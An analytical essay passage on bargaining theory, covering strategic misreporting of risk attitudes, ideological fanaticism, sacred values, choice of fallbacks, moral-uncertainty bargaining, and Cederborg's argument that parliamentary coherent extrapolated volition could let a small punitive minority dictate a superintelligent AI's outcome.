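In the earlier case, a party with square-root utility bargains with a party with linear utility, and the fallback is zero. The square-root party gets a third, because √x × (1 − x) is largest when its share x is 1/3. If it pretends to have linear utility, it gets a half, which raises its true utility from about 0.58 to 0.71. The honest linear party's share drops from two thirds to a half.

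Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed this kind of misreporting. If the parties are dividing a single good and may not claim to enjoy risk, both claim linear values and end up with equal shares. A party that really has linear values has nothing to exaggerate, and Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, points out that the outcome, though equal, favours whoever had more room to lie.

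Gómez then lets both parties claim to like risk, since a party willing to lie about its preferences has no reason to stop at claiming they are linear. In the same example, the cautious party can now end up with anything from a quarter to a half. If the parties claim too much for both claims to be met, a coin toss decides who gets everything. The cautious party values that coin toss as much as a guaranteed quarter, so it won't accept less than a quarter, and the linear party won't accept less than a half. Whichever party commits to a claim first can choose the end of the range it prefers.

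A false all-or-nothing demand can have the same effect. If the linear party claims that anything less than 75 of the 100 units is worthless to it, and its cautious opponent answers honestly, the Nash solution gives the linear party 75 units for certain, compared with about 67 if it had told the truth. The lie gains nothing against an honest opponent with linear values. A false demand for 80 units, for example, would succeed with a probability of 62.5 per cent, so the party would get 50 units on average, the same as if it had told the truth.

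The advantage of seeming bold is less general than the 1981 theorem suggests. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that this advantage depends on one bargainer being more cautious about every risk. Someone can be more cautious about almost all risks and still get a better deal against every opponent, as long as they are less afraid of breakdown and of outcomes nearly as bad. So a bluffer mainly needs to hide their fear of breakdown. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that caution can help when the agreement is a lottery that might leave someone worse off than no deal, because the cautious party needs better terms before it will sign. Osborne found that bargainers may want to seem more risk-averse than they are in a model where they are unsure how cautious their opponents are.

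These results assume that each side can convince the other that its claims are sincere. In a real negotiation, it is hard to tell a sincere absolute demand from a bluff, because a party that was bluffing would use the same words as one that was sincere.

### Ideological fanaticism

Althaus and co-authors (2026) think sincerely uncompromising people are common and have done enormous harm. They define ideological fanaticism by three traits that reinforce each other: dogmatic certainty, a division of the world into a good "us" and a hated, evil "them", and a willingness to use any amount of violence for the cause. By their count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, measured by deaths from intentional mass killing. The exceptions are King Leopold's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, mainly to rivalry between states.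 The ten atrocities account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in the 116 events that killed more than 100,000 people each. They estimate, very roughly and mostly from surveys about support for ideological violence, that between 500 million and a billion people alive today could count as fanatics.

On their account, fanatics tend to find no victory complete enough, to want their enemies to suffer, and to see compromise as betrayal. Nazi ideology required the elimination of the Jews, so no shared arrangement could have satisfied both Nazis and Jews. Even so, Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Fanatics will evidently make deals with people they hate when it suits them, though they may later break those deals. We also can't infer from a death toll what the people responsible would have accepted to stop.

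The clearest evidence of hostile preferences in this work comes from a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, which asked about extreme and eternal punishment. Some respondents agreed that a hell should be created and also, in separate questions, chose "forever" as a punishment and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved unbearable pain for ever. Among the 1,084 people who met the inclusion criteria, about a third of the sample, they made up 11 to 14 per cent in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. According to the paper, answers to such abstract questions are unreliable, and many people answered inconsistently. The survey shows that some people will endorse hostile preferences on a questionnaire, but not that they would act on them or turn down a good offer to give them up.

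Readers who replied to Althaus and co-authors disagreed about how much mass violence fanaticism explains. One argued that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism came from imbalances of power, and that many ideological wars would have happened without the ideology. But he blamed ideology for the Great Purge, Stalin's campaign of mass arrests and executions. A defender of the essay answered that a pure conqueror would at least be open to moral trade, while a fanatic might want to inflict suffering for its own sake. If that is right, fanatics could be a greater obstacle to bargaining even if conquerors have killed more people.

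Another reader raised the anti-communist massacres of 1965–66 in Indonesia, which killed between 500,000 and a million people with American encouragement. The reply was that fanatical anti-communism had driven them, and that liberal democracies had betrayed their own principles. A third reader asked whether this excused liberalism by definition, since Marxists say much the same about communist atrocities. The objection has some force, because counting atrocities can't show that fanaticism causes them if any atrocity bad enough is treated as evidence of fanaticism. The count of eight also depends on judgements about which motives mattered and on starting in 1800, which leaves out most of the slave trade.

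### Money and sacred values

Experiments on sacred values test more directly whether some people refuse to trade. Researchers define a sacred value as one that a person will not give up for any material benefit. Earlier laboratory studies, mostly of American students considering unrealistic scenarios, had led some psychologists to call such values "pseudosacred", because people seemed to find ways around them when offered enough.

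In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) put hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in the deals, but only some rejected them no matter how much their people would benefit. These people, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and around 80 per cent of the refugees.

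Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, settlers considered a basic version in which Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank for peace. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, the Palestinians would instead give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. The students considered giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem, either with nothing added, with $1,000 a year for each Palestinian family for ten years, or with a formal Israeli declaration giving up what Israel believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

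Participants who merely had strong preferences against compromise objected less when a deal included an added benefit, as bargaining theory predicts, but absolutists objected more. Among both settlers and Palestinians, material benefits increased absolutists' anger, disgust and support for violent opposition, with one-tailed p-values below 0.01. Absolutist settlers reacted the same way in another experiment, where the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war or terrorism, instead of money.

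Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Compared with the basic deal, they cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students by about half. They cut intense support for a violent response among settlers by about three quarters, and the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack among refugees by about half. The evidence was weaker for the settlers' overall support for violence (p ≈ 0.06). The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so people probably did not soften because they expected more from it.

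Bluffing does not easily explain this. Someone holding out for a better price should be pleased when the price goes up, and has little to gain from posturing in a survey about imaginary deals. The absolutists behaved more like people who refuse on principle to sell. But they became less hostile when the other side also gave up something sacred, so they were not refusing every exchange. Ginges and colleagues conclude that sacred values are not infinitely valuable, and that people can weigh them against each other even when they will not weigh them against money. On that reading, most of the absolutists did not have strictly lexical values, or at least not ones that put a single claim above everything else.

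Some leaders have said similar things. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, as saying in 2006 that if Israel apologised for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. *Reframing Sacred Values*, which combines surveys of three publics in the conflict with interviews of leaders, also looks for ways past such barriers by changing how each side presents its demands. An apology requires giving up almost no land or money, but it can do political harm to a government whose own supporters hold the opposite view sacred.

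Later work extended the finding, though much of it comes from the same circle of researchers. Atran, in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), says that material offers also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. Values can apparently become sacred during a dispute, so an offer that would have worked early on might fail later. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports brain scans of supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, a militant group associated with Al Qaeda. The scans showed less activity in a region linked to deliberate control when the supporters made choices about sacred values. That fits the idea that they were not calculating costs and benefits, but brain activity alone can't establish it. *What Sustains Wars* concludes from this research that programmes that try to buy off committed extremists could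 well backfire.

The same conflict also provides evidence that sacred values need not rule out a deal. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to evaluate 256 possible peace deals, and found 55 that both publics preferred to the status quo. The most popular ones included freedom of movement for everyone, access to holy sites for all, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Open access to a holy site gives both sides something that a border through it would deny to one of them. But a public can prefer a deal overall while a large minority finds it intolerable, and the settlers and refugees whom Ginges and colleagues surveyed are the people a peace agreement would affect most. If such a minority can block or fight the deal, the wider public's support may not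 be enough.

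## Choosing what happens if no agreement is reached

The Israelis and Palestinians who judged those 256 possible peace deals could compare each one with the status quo, which they would keep if talks failed. Parties dividing distant galaxies, or setting the aims of an AI that nobody has built yet, have no obvious baseline like this, so somebody has to predict what would happen without a deal or decide it in advance.

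One option is to keep the status quo if talks fail, which gives leverage to whoever is content with things as they are. Nobody uses distant galaxies today, so a group that wants them left untouched gets everything it wants if talks fail, and it can veto any plan to settle them. People who are badly off now start from a weak position. Everyone can observe the present, but it will change while the parties talk, especially during a race to build powerful AI. The parties would therefore have to forecast what will happen without a deal, or have someone enforce a freeze on current conditions. People who think nobody should lose what they already have may find this option fair, but those who think existing holdings are unjust will not.

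Using the expected result of open conflict as the fallback favours the strong, as in Tomasik's race, where each side's fallback was its odds of winning. The parties have to estimate who would win and how much the fighting would destroy. If the conflict would involve weapons that don't exist yet, they would mostly be guessing, and each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Few people would call this fallback fair, but they may accept deals based on it because a party that expects more from fighting than from signing won't sign. This fallback also rewards parties for making the conflict worse for their opponents, so threats influence the bargain.

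A random-dictator fallback gives total control to one party chosen by lot. If each party has the same chance, wealth and military strength don't matter, which is the main argument for its fairness. It requires only a list of the parties and what each would do with total control, not a forecast of a war. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that this fallback is undefined when one party has several favourite outcomes that the others rank differently. Tomasik's egoist, for example, doesn't care what happens to most of the universe, so nobody else can say what her victory would be worth to them. The lottery gives leverage to parties that don't mind risk and to those whose victory the others most fear.

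The fourth possibility gives each party a fixed share of the resources to use as it likes. Nobody has to know the total in advance, because a party can be promised "1 per cent of whatever we find". But this doesn't work for the goals of a single AI, and someone has to decide whether to set the shares by population, wealth or something else. This fallback gives the most protection to cautious parties, who would hate to lose everything. Its claim to fairness is much like that of private property, and it has a similar weakness, since one party can still use its share in ways that are terrible for everyone else.

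### Moral theories as bargainers

Philosophers have worked through several of these fallbacks in a simpler setting, the mind of one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat each theory as a bargainer. Its utility is choiceworthiness, a measure of how strongly the theory supports an act, and its weight is the person's credence in it, or how likely the person thinks it is to be true. For two theories with credences p₁ and p₂, the person should choose the act, or the lottery over acts, that maximises

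(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

This is the weighted Nash solution, with credence in place of bargaining power. Splitting a theory into two identical copies does not change the result, because the copies' weights add up to the original's weight.

The theories are not really negotiating, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore look for a fallback that produces sensible advice. They discuss several without adopting any, including doing nothing, doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds, and a random dictator, where a randomly chosen theory decides and each theory's chance equals its credence. Greaves adopts the random dictator in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, an undated set of slides.

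Another candidate gives every theory the worst result available to it. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker called Abdullah is torn between a utilitarian theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He has three applications, which the theories score as follows:

| Application | All-species score | Humans-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
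| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |

The worst scores, which set the fallback, are 10 on the all-species theory and 0 on the humans-only theory. If his credence is evenly split, the Nash solution is to fund the eradication project, with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, since the other two applications give a product of zero. Then a fourth applicant proposes injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals, which scores −50 and 0. Nobody wants to fund this, but it lowers the all-species theory's fallback from 10 to −50. Eradication now gives 65 × 9 = 585 and cash gives 60 × 10 = 600, so the money goes to cash, which scores higher on the humans-only theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this kind of shift as a reason to set the fallback without counting options that are no better than an alternative on any theory and worse on some.

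If there are only two acts to choose from and the theories disagree, a random-dictator fallback determines the outcome. In her slides, Greaves imagines someone with 90 per cent credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10 per cent credence that it is seriously wrong. The fallback gives a 90 per cent chance of eating meat, and no other lottery is better on both theories, so the Nash solution is that same lottery, however serious the wrong might be.

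Adding a third act can change the answer. Suppose each theory's favourite act scores 1 on that theory and 0 on the other, while a compromise scores 0.7 on both. If the fallback is zero for both theories, the Nash solution is the compromise whenever the credence in each theory is between 30 and 70 per cent.

### Why enormous stakes need not dominate

The leading rival to bargaining is to maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC). This means multiplying each theory's score for an act by the person's credence in the theory, adding up the results and choosing the act with the highest total. An unlikely theory can determine the choice if its scores are large enough. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, gives the example of choosing between two acts that are sure to succeed, saving one life and converting someone to a religion. The conversion is worth a billion lives if the religion is true,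 and the chance of that is one in a million. Under MEC, the conversion is therefore worth a thousand lives, so it is the better choice. Philosophers call this fanaticism, though they disagree about whether it is a mistake.

The Nash solution does not depend on the overall size of a theory's scores. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a billion also multiplies its gain over the fallback by a billion for every possible act. The product of the theories' gains then rises by the same factor for every act, so the best act stays the same. A theory can therefore gain an advantage only through how it compares outcomes on its own scale, not through larger stated stakes.

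This does not rule out fanaticism altogether. Suppose someone has 99 per cent credence in common-sense morality and 1 per cent in a strange theory, and must choose either the act that one of the theories ranks highest or a lottery between the two acts. If the fallback gives each theory its worst result, the Nash solution is a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of the act the strange theory ranks highest.

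Suppose instead that the fallback is a catastrophe according to common-sense morality, a hundred times as far below the strange act as the strange act is below the common-sense act. According to the strange theory, the fallback is no worse than the common-sense act. This case meets a condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive, under which the Nash solution chooses the strange act for certain. A bargainer with 99 per cent of the weight can therefore lose completely if a breakdown would be much worse for it than for the other side. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet the condition, partly because it depends on the choice of fallback.

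### One decision or all of them at once

The Nash solution can also depend on how many decisions go into the same bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who gives equal credence to utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. Under utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but giving the money to reduce extinction risk matters far more. Under common-sense morality, giving the money to help homeless people is slightly better, but not killing matters far more.

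If Jenny treats the decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one decision, she can settle each question by the theory that gives it more weight. She then lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. On a scale from −10 to 10, this scores 9 on both theories, while the two coin tosses would score 0 on average. People who care about different things gain from moral trade in the same way.

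Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a problem for the approach. In principle, Jenny should bargain over every decision she will ever make, but nobody can do that, and any smaller set of decisions seems arbitrary. MEC avoids this problem as long as the theories agree that the decisions are morally separate.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how the Nash solution handles risk. Many people who can't decide between a poverty charity and an animal charity want to split their money between them. If each theory values its charity linearly, the Nash solution allows this, but it equally allows them to toss a suitably weighted coin and give everything to the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their money would be just as happy with the coin. Bargaining is also not the only way to stop a theory from gaining influence by assigning large numbers. One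 version of MEC first rescales the theories so that their scores are equally spread out over the available acts, and it behaves like the Nash solution in many cases.

For these reasons, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred some version of MEC in their 2019 draft, though they thought that bargaining's greater resistance to fanaticism might be the best argument against that conclusion. They still called MEC superior in the abstract listed with their 2023 working paper. In the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, however, they call it an open question which of the two approaches is better, so the draft's preference for MEC should not count as their final view.

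### Giving each theory its own share

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025), published in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, gives a more favourable account of bargaining. It proposes that each theory own a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. If the theories can't agree, the fallback is for each to spend its own share. Someone with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours deworming programmes and 40 per cent in one that favours soup kitchens would split her donations 60–40. Under MEC, she would instead give everything to deworming if each theory rated its own charity five times as highly as the other on a shared scale.

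Bargaining changes this split only when every theory can do better. In one example, Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and a theory on which creating anyone is wrong. Without a bargain, half her money would go to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories. If giving all the money to fertility treatment or contraception scores 10 on the theory that favours it and −10 on the other, while giving it all to nets scores 3 on both, the Nash solution spends everything on nets, which raises the score on each theory from 0 to 3.

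Many decisions don't involve anything divisible, so Kaczmarek and colleagues also suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding equal to its credence. The theories can make contracts before the draw. This is the random-dictator fallback again, and it can work well when a good compromise exists. But in another example, a person with 10 per cent credence that he should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others would have a 10 per cent chance of doing so. One of the three co-authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They also suggest that the person could instead do whatever the lottery would most probably have selected. He would then not push the man, but a theory with low credence would get nothing when it couldn't make a deal, no matter how much it had at stake.

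Kaczmarek and colleagues reply to the problem about Jenny by suggesting that a bargain should cover whatever plans a person can decide on at the time. Almost anyone could decide both of Jenny's questions together, though nobody could settle an entire life in advance. This is a reasonable way to choose the bundle, but it makes the right act depend on how far ahead a person can plan, and the details depend on what counts as being able to decide. The theory also assumes that credence should work like ownership, which it bases on an analogy with markets rather than deriving it from anything more basic.

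Plant's earlier essay gives a less formal account of the same idea, which he calls internal bargaining. He finds it more plausible than MEC, partly because a theory with a tiny credence gets only a tiny share of the money. Suppose the bargainer for one theory has £1,000 to spend on saving lives, and the bargainer for a rival theory has £1 to spend on reducing the population. Plant thinks the richer bargainer might refuse to put everything into a third cause that both like, and instead let the poorer one cancel out £1 of its work. Both could still gain by each moving £1 to the third cause. But the poorer bargainer can't extract much, because it can only undo as much as it can pay for.

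Plant also points out that a theory's representative will oppose further study of philosophy if it expects this to lower the person's credence in the theory, even though learning more is normally a good idea. He admits that the bargaining is a metaphor, and that changing its details can produce different answers. He also considers whether the stronger theory's representative might overpower the weaker one's, which is the closest this literature comes to using open conflict as a fallback. He expects this to be rare, because a representative who wins by force will later need the rival's share of the person's time and money, and so has a reason to cooperate.

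### What changes when the bargainers are real

Plant's reason for expecting cooperation might not hold between real parties. A group that gained permanent control of the most powerful AI would never need anything from the losers again. Real parties also need someone to enforce the deal, and sometimes the fallback, whereas a person bargaining between theories in their own mind carries out the result themselves. If a designer announces equal shares for two parties, but one of them could seize 60 per cent by force without losing anything, that party has no reason to accept 50 per cent unless somebody can stop it.

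The weights also need a new basis. Credence makes sense as a weight for theories, because a person has some reason to give more influence to a theory that is more likely to be true. Between real parties, the weights might reflect population, wealth or power, and the parties will disagree about which to use. A party whose weight depends on how many people share its view may also oppose any inquiry that could change those people's minds.

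The Nash solution's protection against inflated stakes carries over to real parties. A group gets no more by claiming that its values matter a billion times as much as everyone else's. But a real party reports its own preferences, so it can still gain by lying about how it compares outcomes, for example by pretending not to fear a breakdown. Moral theories can't lie or make threats. In Abdullah's case, the all-species theory ended up in a weaker bargaining position because someone happened to propose a cruel experiment, but a real party that understood how the fallback worked could propose one on purpose to weaken an opponent.

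Lotteries are also more dangerous when they decide who controls the whole future. Someone who tosses a coin for many small moral decisions will probably give each theory roughly its share over time, but a single lottery has no later rounds to even out the result. In *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (2021), Newberry and Ord build their preferred decision procedure around a voting rule that gives each option a chance of winning in proportion to its votes. Such a rule may be harmless for choosing a charity, but it is much riskier if the winner controls an AI that can reshape the world.

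### Ninety-nine ordinary parties and one that wants everything

Suppose a hundred parties with equal weights have 100 units of resources to divide. Ninety-nine are ordinary parties, which value each additional unit less than the last. An ordinary party's utility is the square root of the number of units it holds, so it gets 0 from no units, 1 from one unit and 10 from all 100. The hundredth party has linear values, and if it won total control, it would use everything and leave the others with nothing.

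This all-consuming party values a certain unit and a 1 per cent chance of all 100 units equally. An ordinary party values the certain unit at 1 but the gamble at only 0.1, the same as a certain hundredth of a unit. Replacing equal shares with a random dictator therefore makes the fallback much worse for every other party, while its value to the all-consuming party stays the same.

With equal shares as the fallback, nobody can gain unless someone else loses, so each party keeps one unit. If the fallback is instead a random dictator chosen by lottery, the Nash solution gives the all-consuming party about 2.8 units and each of the others about 0.98. The all-consuming party gets more because the others fear the lottery more than it does. The other ninety-nine can reduce that fear by first agreeing among themselves to share the prize if any of them wins. If that pact becomes their new fallback,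 the all-consuming party gets only about 1.01 units.

The pact works so well only because a party with linear values will accept a modest share in place of a gamble. Suppose instead that the hundredth party has an all-or-nothing demand for total control. If the fallback is a random dictator, it will reject any deal that gives it less than a 1 per cent chance of taking everything, whatever pact the others make. Without a pact, the Nash solution raises its chance to about 1.9 per cent. If the fallback is equal shares, it could offer the others only its one unit, and the Nash solution would give it a chance of about one in 20,000 in return. The others could also refuse to trade, and then they would face no risk from it.

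These figures probably understate the danger, because the scale stops at zero, the value of having nothing, and a dictator might do much worse to people than take their resources. If an ordinary party scored life under such a dictator at −100, a 1 per cent chance of it would cancel out the value of a 99 per cent chance of slightly more than one unit. If the fallback were equal shares, each party could do only as much harm as one unit allows, but this protects the others only if somebody can stop that party from using its unit to seize the other 99.

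## How a punitive minority can gain power in a parliament of values

A lottery over who decides everything also plays a part in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), one of the best-known proposals for what a superintelligent AI should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He starts with the example of one person, Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so anyone who wanted to help Fred would give him box B. The AI would correct everyone's wishes in this way, on much harder questions, and act where the corrected wishes agree.

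When people disagree, the 2004 version considers how strong and settled their preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel out a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Objections carry more weight than requests, so the AI needs far less agreement to leave something undone than to do it. A few people who wanted everyone else punished would presumably fail, because nearly everyone else would object. But Yudkowsky offered only rough ideas and no procedure for weighing one person's wishes against another's.

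### A parliament whose delegates expect a lottery

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested one such procedure for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. If someone gives 90 per cent credence to egoism and 10 per cent to utilitarianism, the parliament mostly lets them live selfishly. But the utilitarian delegates can give up their influence on other matters to secure part of the person's income for research on existential risks.

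With ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51 per cent of the delegates would always win and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never has to act on an unlucky draw.

Newberry and Ord worked this out more fully in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*. In their example, Kira is choosing dinner and has 100 delegates. Forty care only about human welfare and favour the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams and favour linguine with clams, 10 care about all animals and favour lentil curry, and 20 object only to pork. Few delegates rank the curry first, but none strongly objects to it. Newberry and Ord expect it to win, because the delegates who strongly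 object to the pie or the clams will bargain to keep those options out of the lottery.

They also expect the parliament to resist the kind of fanaticism that affects maximising expected choiceworthiness. A theory's credence fixes its number of delegates, so it can't gain more by assigning higher stakes to an issue.

Yudkowsky's 2016 entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, proposes using the same parliament for CEV. In this version, called Parliamentarian CEV (PCEV), the delegates represent people instead of theories. One attraction is that vegans would not have to seize control of the AI to protect animals. If most people gained little from hurting animals, a small group that cared strongly could use its influence to prevent it. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* also favours a parliamentary approach to aligning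 AI, and suggests ways to develop and test one.

### How a few fanatics could win

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argues that PCEV could let a tiny group of fanatics decide how the AI treats everyone else. He assumes that each delegate represents one person perfectly, which rules out problems caused by misunderstanding. He also has the delegates vote only once, on which successor AI to build, because separate votes can produce a cycle. For example, if a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

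Suppose a few people regard everyone else as heretics who deserve the worst punishment an AI can devise. All the delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, so they expect even a handful of votes for this punishment to give it some chance of happening. The fanatics' delegates plan to vote for it, and the only thing the heretics' delegates can offer them is a lesser punishment. The fanatics would prefer a large chance of the lesser punishment to a small chance of the worst one. If most heretics have the same preference, their delegates agree to vote for the lesser punishment. It then has the most votes, so the AI carries it out.

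The heretics have given in to a danger that did not exist. If they had refused, the fanatics would have lost because they had so few votes. But the trick that protects minorities works only if the delegates don't know this.

The lesser punishment can be extremely bad, as long as the AI can think of something much worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. A reader who reviewed the post pointed out that the problem also arises on a small scale, with five people, some cake and one sadist who likes spanking. If the other four value cake at 1 and a hard spanking at −10, a one-in-five chance of the spanking instead of cake gives them an average of −1.2, so they would all rather accept a light spanking that they value at −1.

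The fanatics never make a threat. They vote for the outcome they most want, as every other delegate does, and would do so even if nobody offered them anything. Because they have a hostile preference, refusing to give in would not change their votes. Their power comes from how much the other delegates fear the result. Newberry and Ord's protection against fanaticism doesn't help, because it stops delegates from gaining influence by caring more about an outcome themselves. Cederborg later added that the flaw is easy to miss in the original setting, where delegates represent moral theories that one person finds plausible and rarely want to hurt each other, whereas some people do want to hurt others.

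### The argument in numbers

Cederborg does not assign utilities to these outcomes, so the following numbers are invented for illustration. A parliament has 99 ordinary delegates and one fanatic. Each ordinary delegate values the majority's favourite outcome at 1, the lesser punishment at −10 and the maximum punishment at −M. The fanatic values the same three outcomes at 0, 0.5 and 1. Without a deal, the delegates expect a 99 per cent chance of the majority's favourite and a 1 per cent chance of the maximum punishment. To an ordinary delegate, this is worth

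0.99 − 0.01M

The lesser punishment is better than the lottery once M exceeds about 1,100. The fanatic prefers it too, since it is worth 0.5 to him and the lottery is worth only 0.01.

But both sides would also prefer some much milder deals to the lottery. The fanatic should accept any deal that gives the lesser punishment more than a 2 per cent chance and otherwise gives the majority its favourite. Once M is above 1,100, the ordinary delegates would accept any chance of the lesser punishment, up to 100 per cent. The bargaining rule determines where in this range the deal falls.

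If a deal gives the lesser punishment a probability of p, each ordinary delegate gains 0.01 + 0.01M − 11p over the lottery, and the fanatic gains 0.5p − 0.01. The symmetric Nash solution, in which all 100 delegates have equal weight, maximises

(0.01 + 0.01M − 11p)⁹⁹ × (0.5p − 0.01)

The best value of p, the chance of the lesser punishment, is (21.79 + 0.01M)/1,100, capped at 1. This chance is about 11 per cent when M is 10,000 and reaches 100 per cent only when M is about 108,000.

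Other rules can give the fanatic far more. One possibility is that the majority bargains as a single party with the same weight as the fanatic, so that its gain counts once in the product instead of 99 times. Another is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have gained. The chance of the lesser punishment is then as follows:

| M | Nash, 100 separate delegates | Nash, majority as one party | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
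|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 3% | 51% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 100% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 93% | 100% | over 99% |

A pact like the one that protected ninety-nine ordinary parties from the all-consuming party would not help here. The ordinary delegates already want the same outcome, and the danger comes from the one vote they don't control.

The final count can change the result again. If the delegates carry out an 11 per cent deal by dividing their votes, 11 vote for the lesser punishment and 89 for the majority's favourite, so the favourite wins and the fanatic gets nothing. Under the symmetric Nash solution, the lesser punishment gets more than half the votes once M exceeds about 53,000, so it is certain to happen. If the delegates instead all voted for a successor AI that draws lots itself, the lesser punishment in the 11 per cent deal would really have an 11 per cent chance. They have no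 reason to prefer either method, because they believe a lottery will settle the vote anyway.

So fanatics can gain a great deal from a parliament of this kind, but how much depends on how bad the worst outcome can be, how the delegates bargain, and how many fanatics there are. If they were one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, M would have to exceed about 11,000 before the others preferred the lesser punishment to the lottery.

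### Whether a different fallback would help

Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note he added to the Arbital entry in 2023. He imagines that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. To the other 99 per cent, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, so they would rather have nothing. He concludes that the 1 per cent could "steal the entire future".

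That is the most they could demand, and they might get much less. If they valued owning all the resources as much as they valued Hell, the symmetric Nash solution would give them only about 2 per cent. But Yudkowsky thinks the danger is more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that it was probably never a good thing for ordinary humans to attempt.

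A different fallback may not be enough. Suppose everyone gets an equal share of the resources if talks fail, and the harm people can do is proportional to what they own. With 1 per cent of the resources, the people who want Hell can create a hundredth of it. The others value that at −1 and their own 99 per cent of the resources at 0.99, so the total is −0.01, the same as in the lottery. Equal shares would help if the fanatics could hurt only people able to keep out of their reach, but not much if the fanatics could use their share to create and torment new minds that everyone else cared about.

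The Arbital entry also describes a check on the result, though Yudkowsky designed it for the case where most of humanity turns out to be selfish. The extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors would get a yes-or-no vote on the AI's plan. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard others if it had unchecked power. This might well stop a mass punishment. A fanatic among the contributors could only accept or reject the plan, not bargain for something in between. But everyone else would depend on the contributors' judgement, which is one of the things CEV was meant to avoid.

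### Whether such fanatics would exist after reflection

PCEV's delegates represent what people would want after learning and reflecting, and reflection might remove the wish to punish. In a 2004 example from Yudkowsky, Fred decides to kill Steve and claims that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. CEV would not count his decision, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. A reader who discussed the problem with Cederborg suggested that heresy might mean nothing to people who knew the truth about the universe, but he gave only a 20 per cent chance that beliefs like the fanatics' would not survive extrapolation.

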